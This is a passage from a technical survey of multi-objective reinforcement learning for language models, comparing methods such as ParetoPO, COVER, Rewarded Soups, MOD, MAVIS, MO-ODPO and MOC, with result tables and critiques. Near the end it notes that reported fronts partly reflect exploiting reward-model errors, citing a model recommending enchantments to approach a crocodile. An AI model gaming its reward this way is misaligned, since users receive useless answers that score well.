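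The two objectives in ParetoPO, correctness and efficiency, conflict less than correctness and brevity do. The efficiency score is highest when a trajectory uses the smallest number of calls that has solved the problem so far, so a correct trajectory with that number of calls is at least as good as any other on both objectives. The objectives conflict only among trajectories that are wrong or use a different number of calls. For example, a correct trajectory with an extra call scores better on correctness but worse on efficiency than a wrong one with the ideal number.

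This may help explain why ParetoPO improved both objectives. On MATH-500, a 1.5B model trained with ParetoPO reached 80.0% accuracy with 0.9 tool calls per problem, while training for accuracy alone gave 77.8% with 2.1 calls. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls add noise and make credit assignment harder. Replacing the ranks with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered accuracy to 77.0%, while removing the dynamic weighting lowered it only to 79.1%. With 500 problems, neither drop is large relative to sampling error.

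Li and colleagues also prove that training converges to what they call Pareto-ascent stationarity. At such a point, no direction both improves every objective and increases the ranking objective. This condition is weaker than Pareto-stationarity because any point where the expected update is zero meets it, even if some other step would improve every objective.

### Nine algorithms compared

Lu and Jiang tested five algorithms that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. The reward-based ones are an equally weighted sum, a Lagrangian method, a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule, PAMA, and the gradient-informed weighting of Lu and colleagues. The gradient-based ones are MGDA and three methods from multi-task learning. Of these three, GradNorm balances the lengths of the gradients, Nash-MTL treats choosing the weights as a bargaining problem, and FAMO tries to equalise the rates of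 progress.

The experiments used nine models, from 1.5B to 8B parameters, and six datasets covering mathematics, instruction following, code, safety and summarisation. On MATH-500, a response could earn one point each for being correct, clear and concise. A clear response had a boxed answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list. To count as concise, a response had to be shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

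An objective suffers interference under their definition if it falls from its peak by more than both a noise threshold and 15% of its observed range, and at least one other objective improves after that peak. They chose 15% because their runs on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of the range, while their runs on three objectives lost between 23% and 45%. An objective can meet this definition and still end far above its starting value.

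On MATH-500, interference appeared in 19 of 30 runs with REINFORCE, which covered three small models and ten methods. Accuracy was the objective that fell in every case. Eighteen of the 19 runs were on two Qwen2.5-1.5B models, one base and one instruction-tuned. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the equally weighted sum caused interference. Without the method that Lu and Jiang designed themselves, the count is 18 of 27. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, all but one of them on the Qwen2.5 models. These counts come from single runs, so differences between methods on the same model may be chance.

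Accuracy might also have fallen because reinforcement learning is unstable. To check this, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone. Each row of the table averages three runs, and the drop is the fall in accuracy from its peak. Accuracy was 0.020 before training.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Drop | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
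| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |
| All three, gradient-informed weights | 0.361 | 0.135 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 112 |

Training on all three objectives more than doubled the drop, so instability explains only part of it. Changing the weights based on gradients made no difference here.

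Interference also appeared on other tasks, again in single runs with equal weights. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 while programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a set of news articles with short summaries, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the model's summaries shrank to about four tokens.

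IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Helpfulness here is measured only by length, up to 150 words, and conciseness is scored as on MATH-500. The results are averages over the last five tests of each run.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Gradient-informed weights | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
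| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Smooth Chebyshev | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |

MGDA scored well on both length rewards but followed fewer instructions than the equally weighted sum. Its accuracy on MATH-500 also fell the most, by 0.42 in a single run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. MGDA's guarantee assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but training uses noisy gradient estimates.

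In 2025 tests by Lu and colleagues, PAMA failed to learn on MATH-500 with either base model. With Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was only 0.34 to 0.38, compared with about 0.8 for fixed objective weights. Its responses averaged over 1,900 tokens, about as long as those of Qwen3-8B-Base at the start of Lu and Jiang's runs, so training had probably changed the model very little.

He and Maghsudi evaluated PAMA with a particular variant of PPO on simpler preference tasks with two objectives, such as writing film reviews that are both positive and long. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was not public, and the two papers with negative results share authors. The negative results therefore suggest that PAMA does not transfer easily to mathematics with three rewards, but they do not contradict He and Maghsudi's results. One possible cause is the minimum-norm rule itself,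 since a base model that solves 2% of problems gives a very weak accuracy signal.

### COVER's covariance floor

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low:

1. For each prompt, compute the covariance between the objective's reward and the advantages of the sampled responses, after clipping.
2. Average over the batch and smooth over training steps to get c̄_m.
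3. If c̄_m is below a target c*_m, multiply the objective's weight by exp(α (c*_m − c̄_m)), where α is a step size. Otherwise leave the weight alone.

The weights never fall, but an objective's share of the total weight falls when the other weights rise. The table shows how the accuracy target affected Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's results on MATH-500, averaged over three runs.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Conciseness | Tokens |
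|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

The best target raised accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. But in the three-run comparison with single-objective training, COVER ended at an accuracy of 0.353, no better than equal weights, so the gain depends on choosing a high target.

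A high target also turns COVER into a steady increase in the weight on accuracy, which a developer could schedule in advance without measuring any covariance. The smoothed covariance usually lies between 0.05 and 0.16, so with a target of 0.20 or more, the weight rises at every step. A target of 0.40 is almost unreachable because, if the advantages have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance cannot exceed the reward's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no reward.

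The closest test of this is on IFEval, where Lu and Jiang compared COVER with training that held the weights fixed at COVER's averages. COVER scored higher on instruction following (0.714 against 0.676) but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764), so neither was better on both measures.

COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. On MBPP it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. On XSum it failed to protect coverage, which lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, before the weights had moved much, and ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under equal weights. Faithfulness, measured by how much of the summary matches the reference, was also lower, at 0.737 compared with 0.794. Both comparisons use single runs. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the best target was only 0.10, and higher targets did not reliably prevent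 accuracy from collapsing.

### Declines that the covariance misses

The sign of the covariance correctly indicated one of four declines. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts and fell by 0.04, while instruction following rose by 0.19. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance. Coverage on XSum and the pass rate on MBPP also fell, although their average covariances were positive.

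Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the law being local, since it describes only one step. This cannot be the whole explanation, because if every small step raised an objective, many such steps would raise it too. Some actual steps must therefore have differed from those in the formula, either because they were too large for the approximation or because a neural network cannot change its responses to each prompt separately.

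A small example shows how shared parameters can cause harm without any negative covariance. Suppose the weights are 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on conciseness, and one parameter controls the chance of a short answer on two prompts, starting at 50%:

- On an easy prompt, both answers are correct. The short one scores 1.0 and the long one 0.6. Accuracy does not vary, so its covariance with the score is 0.
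- On a hard prompt, only the long answer is correct. It scores 0.6 and the short one 0.4, so the covariance is 0.25 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.05.

The law therefore predicts that accuracy will rise. But increasing the log-odds of a short answer raises the expected score at a rate of 0.10 on the easy prompt and lowers it at a rate of 0.05 on the hard one. Training makes both answers shorter, so accuracy falls on the hard prompt.

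In this example, the gradients for accuracy and conciseness point in opposite directions. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between gradients in three models and found mostly non-negative cosines that approached zero during training. These results rule out a strong and lasting conflict, but near-zero cosines between noisy gradients could hide a weak conflict whose effects build up over hundreds of steps.

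### Objectives, optimiser or model

The fall in accuracy is partly a result of weighting the objectives equally. In the table of single-objective runs, the model trained on accuracy alone has a total score of 2.03 across the three objectives, while the model trained on all three has 2.32. The second model scores 0.18 lower on accuracy, but 0.10 higher on clarity and 0.37 higher on conciseness. A developer who finds that loss of accuracy too large would need to change the weights, because a better optimiser for the same weighted sum would not help. The comparison is only approximate, because each run's conciseness score is relative to its own past responses.

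Interference seems to depend more on the model than on the optimiser. With both REINFORCE and GRPO, most algorithms caused interference on the Qwen2.5 models, but few did on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The same divide appears in larger models, where accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama3.1-8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

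To explain the difference between models, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ (V* − V)

Here V is the expected combined score and V* its best possible value. If μ is positive, the gradient can be zero only at the optimum, so training cannot stall anywhere else. They derive

μ = [ s* γ p* / (1 − p*) − 2B σ_max ] / 2B

where p* is the probability of the best response, s* is its score and B is an upper bound on all scores. The numbers σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest rates at which changes in the parameters affect the logits. The factor γ is essentially ε σ_min √(cL), where L is the length of the response, c is at most 1 and measures how well the gradients of different tokens align, and no token has a probability above 1 − ε. Lu and Jiang infer that interference is more likely when the model rarely writes the best response or its token gradients cancel.

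However, μ can never be positive under these assumptions. If each of L tokens has a probability of at most 1 − ε, then p* is at most (1 − ε)^L, so p*/(1 − p*) is at most (1 − ε)/(εL). The positive term in the brackets is then at most B σ_max (1 − ε)/√L, which is less than half of the 2B σ_max subtracted from it. Because μ is negative, the inequality holds trivially and guarantees nothing for any model. The measured accuracies do not fit the explanation well either, since Ministral-8B started far above Qwen3-8B-Base and still declined.

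The conciseness reward could more simply explain at least part of the difference. A response earns this reward if it is shorter than the model's average so far, so a model that shortens its answers faces a lower length limit later. The reward therefore depends on the model's training history, which a MOMDP with a fixed reward function does not allow. The reward also differs between models. Qwen3-8B-Base settled at about 650 tokens, while the other large models fell to about 100, which leaves little room for reasoning. Training the same models with a fixed token limit would show how much of the difference remains when their objectives are the same.

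## Producing a range of trade-offs

The methods described above train a model for one rule, such as one set of weights. But a developer may not know the right weights at training time, and two people using the same model may want different ones. The direct solution is training a separate model for every set of weights, which papers on language models call MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback). This quickly becomes expensive as the number of objectives grows. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

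The table compares the cost of this solution with that of four cheaper approaches, for d objectives.

| Approach | What developers train | What runs for each response | To add an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per set of weights | One model for each combination | One model | Retrain everything |
| Average the parameters | d specialists | One merged model | Train one more specialist |
| Combine during decoding | d specialists, or d small value models | All of them | Train one more |
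| Put the weights in the prompt | One model | One model | Retrain the model |
| Reward added hypervolume | One model | One model, several times per prompt | Retrain the model |

### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes one copy of a reference model for each objective. It then merges the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters, θ = Σ_i w_i θ_i, for any weights w. The merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, and changing w requires no training. The copies must have the same architecture and the same starting point.

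Under a KL penalty, the true optimum for a weighted sum is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists, as shown earlier. This amounts to averaging their log-probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging their parameters only in special cases. Shi and colleagues give the example of specialists that differ only in a final linear layer, where averaging the parameters also averages the logits.

In deeper layers, parameters multiply one another. Suppose a logit is the product of two parameters that both start at 1. One specialist raises the first parameter to 3 and the other raises the second to 3, so each specialist's logit is 3. Averaging their parameters gives 2 and 2, which produce a logit of 4. Sign changes can do more damage. Parameters of −1 and −1 give the same logit as 1 and 1, but averaging the two pairs gives a logit of zero. Shi and colleagues point out that attention layers allow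 this kind of sign change, although specialists that start from the same model are unlikely to end up so far apart.

They also prove that, with a KL penalty, there are rewards and networks for which no average of the specialists' parameters is optimal. Even when some average is optimal, its coefficients may differ from the user's weights. The proof is by counterexample, so it does not establish how large the error is in real models.

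A more practical problem is that each specialist has trained on only one objective and may do badly on the others. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, tested a version of Rewarded Soups whose specialists had trained on preference pairs. It reached the highest scores on each single objective but gave weaker compromises between them, which they attribute to the specialists' single-objective training. Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 successor, draws random weights for the objectives at each training step and trains the parameters for all objectives together. It can also share some parameters between objectives. Serving many users remains awkward because the software has to build a new merged model for each set of objective weights and cannot process requests with different weights in one batch.

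### Combining models one token at a time

The multi-objective decoding (MOD) method of Shi and colleagues also starts from specialists but combines their predictions instead of their parameters. At each step, every specialist computes its next-token probabilities, and the software picks the token a with the highest value of

Π_i π_i(a | s)^(w_i)

The specialists can differ in size and architecture as long as they use the same tokens. The drawback is that all of them have to run for every response.

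This rule is a geometric mean of next-token distributions, which differs from the geometric mean of distributions over whole responses. Let N(s) be the sum of the product above over all possible next tokens. If the software samples from the combined distribution, it divides by N(s) at every step, so the probability of a complete response is

Π_i π_i(y | x)^(w_i) / Π_t N(s_t)

The correct formula divides by the same constant for every response, but combining the specialists token by token divides by a number that depends on the states the response passes through. N(s) is 1 where the specialists agree and smaller where they disagree, so combining token by token gives too much probability to responses that pass through states where they disagree.

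In the running example at β = 0.1, the correctness specialist almost always opens with "Sunlight" and the brevity specialist with "Ocean". N is 0.297 after "Sunlight" and 0.392 after "Ocean". With equal weights, the two ways of combining the specialists give these probabilities:

| What is combined | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.399 | 0.054 |
| Next tokens | 0.449 | 0.165 | 0.340 | 0.046 |

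Although the weights are equal, average correctness is 0.518 and average brevity is 0.431, instead of 0.474 each. An exact next-token rule would have to look ahead to account for how much the specialists will disagree later.

MOD has the same problem, even though it always takes the top token instead of sampling. With weights of 0.48 on correctness and 0.52 on brevity, C has the highest weighted sum, but MOD starts with "Sunlight" and produces A. Shi and colleagues list token-level decoding among the limitations of their method.

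Even so, the method worked well in tests. When it combined three Llama-2 7B specialists with equal weights, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it earned 12.8% more reward overall than Rewarded Soups. It did worse than separately trained MORLHF models in trading off harmlessness against humour. Another test combined three quite different models: a 7B model for code, a 13B model tuned for safety and a 13B model tuned for general quality. The table gives the results, in percentages, for two reasoning tests, a coding test and a test for toxic output.

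| Model or weights (code, safety, quality) | BBH reasoning | GSM mathematics | Coding | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33 | 41.7 | 5 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49 | 35.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

A combination can perform better or worse than every model in it. The last one is better at coding than all three models, while the one with nearly equal weights is worse than all three. A developer therefore has to test a set of weights before relying on it.

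### Guiding one model with several value functions

MAVIS, the value-guided method of Carleton and colleagues described earlier, replaces the large specialists with one reference model and a small value model per objective. Let V_i(s, a) be the predicted final score on objective i if token a comes next. The software considers only the reference model's most probable tokens and samples from

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp( Σ_i w_i V_i(s, a) / β )

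To train a value model, the software generates many responses to each prompt, which share a beginning and branch at random points. A reward model scores the finished responses, and each partial response gets the average score of the finished responses that continue it. The value model learns to predict these averages. With Llama-2 7B, Carleton and colleagues used four rounds of this training for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour.

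The proof of steady improvement covers one objective, and MAVIS extends the rule to several by analogy. If every V_i were the exact optimal value, including the KL penalty, each specialist's next-token probabilities would be proportional to π_ref exp(V_i / β). MAVIS would then give the same distribution as the token-by-token geometric mean, with the same bias towards "Sunlight" in the example.

On single objectives, MAVIS mostly earned more reward than PPO. For helpfulness with the 7B model, MAVIS scored 2.31 at a KL divergence of 18.6, and PPO scored 2.10 at 17.8. For humour, the rewards were almost equal, at 2.38 and 2.36, but MAVIS had a divergence of only 3.8, compared with 10.4 for PPO.

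Carleton and colleagues also used another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to compare responses to 100 prompts, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that MAVIS won.

| Opponent | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 67.5 | 62 |
| MOD | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| Online DPO with the weights in the prompt | 35.5 | 62 |

With 100 prompts, the standard error can be as large as five points, so the wins over MOD are uncertain, but the loss in the bottom row is clear. The design of the comparison with PPO also favours MAVIS, because Carleton and colleagues added training rounds until MAVIS achieved a higher reward than the baselines on the test prompts at a similar or lower KL divergence.

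Training MAVIS took about as long as fine-tuning specialists with PPO (19.3 GPU-hours versus 17 for two objectives with the 13B model). Decoding is slower because the value models have to score every candidate token. To speed up decoding, Carleton and colleagues trained one value model with three outputs to imitate the three separate ones. With this single model, MAVIS still earned a higher combined reward than Rewarded Soups at five of six sets of weights.

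### Putting the weights in the prompt

A single model can also learn to follow weights given in its input. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), from 2024, does this with supervised fine-tuning. Developers score existing responses, write the scores into the prompts, and train the model to reproduce each response from its scores. In the running example, the model would learn to write A after "correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1". When someone uses the model, the software converts their weights into target scores. These targets have to be realistic, because no response scores 0.9 on both objectives. Developers then train the model further on the best of its own responses, but Gupta and colleagues found that the results soon stopped improving.

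Their own method, MO-ODPO, uses preference pairs:

1. The software draws random weights and writes them at the start of the prompt.
2. The model writes two responses.
3. Reward models score both responses on every objective, without seeing the weights.
4. The response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one, and the model takes a DPO training step on the pair.

If the two responses are A and C, A is preferred when the weight on correctness is 0.7, and C when it is 0.3. The model can fit both labels only by using the weights in the prompt. However, the labels don't include how much better the preferred response is. A leads by 0.16 at a weight of 0.6 and by 0.8 at a weight of 1, but the label is the same in both cases.

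Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on two tasks with two rewards each. Dialogue was rewarded for helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries for quality and factual support. All methods used similar amounts of compute. At 11 sets of weights, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, RiC and a reinforcement learning method with the same kind of prompt. It did not dominate the front of the method that averages the parameters of specialists trained on preference pairs, because those specialists scored higher at the extremes.

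The two groups that tested MO-ODPO disagree about how well it follows the weights. Gupta and colleagues report evenly spaced results across the front. Carleton and colleagues, who trained their own version on Llama-2, found that it sometimes matched or exceeded MAVIS's front but responded far less to changes in the weights. The groups used different base models and training lengths, and either could explain the disagreement.

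### MOC

Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which He and colleagues published in 2026, adds a penalty for ignoring the weights. It trains one model with PPO on two terms. The first is the usual weighted sum of rewards. The second subtracts

max(0, MSE(average rewards, w) − 0.1)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the average reward vector and the weight vector. A minimum-norm rule like MGDA's, computed from advantages to save time, balances the two terms. The weights therefore act as a target for the rewards as well as a measure of importance.

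In a small test game, a fisherman spends each step either fishing or gathering wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time. Every policy earns about 100 points in total over 200 steps, so the Pareto front is a straight line. With unequal weights, the weighted sum is highest when the fisherman only fishes or only gathers wood, and PPO trained on that sum mostly learned one or the other. MOC's policies divided the time roughly in proportion to the weights. PPO was maximising the weighted sum, so the results reflect a difference in goals more than a failure of optimisation.

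The target does not fit the reward scale well. He and colleagues rescale each reward so that an average response scores 1, but the weights sum to 1. With two equally weighted rewards, the target is (0.5, 0.5), while an average response scores (1, 1). The second term therefore pushes both rewards down while the first pushes them up.

The method nevertheless did well in tests with Llama-2 7B, which He and colleagues trained on a single GPU. The table gives hypervolumes for two pairs of objectives.

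| Method | Sets of weights | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| RiC | 11 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

Both the penalty and the weighted sum contributed. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, removing the penalty lowered the hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3, and removing the weighted sum lowered it to 1.9. The penalty also made the results follow the weights more closely. The rank correlations that He and colleagues report imply that, of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven sets of weights, one was in the wrong order with the full method and 12 were without the penalty.

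### Rewarding what a response adds to a set

Users sometimes prefer to choose from several finished responses. A model can learn to provide them if it writes responses one after another and the reward for each is the hypervolume it adds to the set so far. In the running example with the reference point at (0, 0), B adds 0.16 as the first response, while A, C or D would add 0.09. After B, A adds 0.05, and C then adds another 0.05. D adds nothing after that, and neither does a repeat of an earlier response. The method therefore collects the whole front of single responses, including B, which no weighted sum selects. The hypervolume-guided weights in the previous section could not do this because they scaled every response's reward by the same factor.

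*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to circuit design. The models write code that describes a digital circuit, and the objectives are low power, short delay and small area. A designer builds one circuit, not a random mixture of two, so a circuit like B can be the best choice.

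Training works as follows:

1. The prompt contains a specification and the circuits found so far, with their power, delay and area.
2. The model writes eight candidates for the next circuit. A simulator tests whether each one works, and other tools estimate its power, delay and area.
3. For each objective, the software divides a known solution's figure by the candidate's, so a circuit that uses half the power scores 2.
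4. A circuit that fails the test earns 0, while a working one earns 1 plus the hypervolume it adds. GRPO updates the model from these rewards.
5. After each round, the candidate that added the most joins the list of earlier circuits in new training prompts.

The reward for a circuit depends on the earlier ones, but the process is still Markovian because the prompt lists them.

For the first circuit, the added hypervolume is the product of the three scores, which is also the combined reward in two of the baselines. One of those baselines uses the same sequential training. The two rewards differ only from the second circuit onward, when the product still gives full reward for a repeated circuit.

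Takeshita and colleagues tested a 3B and a 7B model on 45 design problems. They divided each method's hypervolume by that of the best circuits from all methods combined. The table gives this ratio as a percentage after one circuit and after ten.

| Training reward | 3B, one | 3B, ten | 7B, one | 7B, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 38.4 |
| Product, one circuit at a time | 10.4 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 37.8 |
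| Working circuits only, sequential | 15.5 | 19.2 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Product, sequential | 17.2 | 21.6 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| Added hypervolume, sequential | 22.9 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 43.2 |

The other two sequential models often wrote the same circuit ten times. A penalty for repetition made their circuits more varied, but they still did worse than the new method, so the new method's reward does more than discourage copies. But with the 3B model, the new method leads after just one circuit, when its reward is the same as the product. That part of the gain must come from the training prompts or from variation between runs.

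After ten circuits, the new method leads the same model without further training by 13.3 points for the 3B model (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 24.8) and by 4.8 points for the 7B model (0.6 to 9.0). These intervals cover variation across problems and repeated tests, but not across training runs. When Takeshita and colleagues pooled the circuits from 30 tests, the 7B model without further training did about as well as the new method. The method therefore finds a varied set faster, but may not find circuits that the original model would never write.

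Computing the hypervolume gets harder as objectives are added, and the prompt can hold only a limited number of earlier circuits. Takeshita and colleagues also trained on only 78 problems, which they selected because area and delay conflicted in them.

### Comparing fronts

If every point on one front is dominated by a point on another, the second front is better for anyone who wants more of each objective. But real fronts often cross. Gupta and colleagues' specialists were better at the extremes and MO-ODPO was better in between, so the choice between them depends on which weights users are likely to ask for.

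Hypervolume reduces such cases to a single number, but the reference point can affect how large the difference looks. In the MOC tests, RiC's hypervolume for humour and helpfulness was 6.7, less than half of MOC's. In a second test, with weights that MOC had not trained on, RiC scored between 16.3 and 16.7, and MOC's lead was only 2% to 21%. He and colleagues explain that the new weights do not span the full front, but that should make hypervolumes smaller. A lower reference point more likely explains the increase. They report a reference point of (−3, −3) for the second test and none for the first.

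Hypervolume also depends on the number of points, because each extra point that no other point dominates increases it. He et al. evaluated MOC at 11 sets of weights but MODPO, another preference-based method, at only one. MOC's hypervolume was 10.2 and MODPO's was 3.7, but some of that gap would exist even if the two methods were equally good.

Kendall's tau is the usual measure of whether the results follow the requested weights. It takes the number of pairs in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order and divides by the total number of pairs. It ignores the distance between results, so a model that barely changes its behaviour can still score a perfect 1 if every change is in the right direction. Hypervolume accounts for distance but not for which weights produced which point, so papers need to report both measures.

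Fronts are also hard to compare when the models have moved different distances from the reference model. As the running example showed, a weaker KL penalty can raise every average reward by itself. Carleton and colleagues report KL divergences for this reason. Shi and colleagues could not report them, because MOD picks tokens without sampling.

Most of these fronts use scores from the same reward models that the methods trained on, so they partly measure how well a method exploits those models' errors. In one of MOC's examples, a user asks how to approach a crocodile safely, and the model, with equal weights on humour and helpfulness, recommends enchantments and leather armour. He and colleagues present this as a successful balance, but the advice is useless. Gains in reward can also look less impressive when an outside judge compares the responses. MAVIS beat PARM, a method with one larger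 value model that takes the weights as input, by 36% on helpfulness reward and 22% on harmlessness reward. The Qwen judge preferred MAVIS's responses in only 52% of comparisons, although it compared them at equal weights and the reward gains came from the extreme weights.

Most tests use two objectives. In a test with three, MOC's hypervolume was 50.3 and RiC's was 27.6, but MOC's average Kendall's tau was 0.66, compared with 1.00 for both pairs of objectives in the two-objective tests. The three-objective test used 11 sets of weights, which cover a three-objective front much more thinly than a two-objective one.
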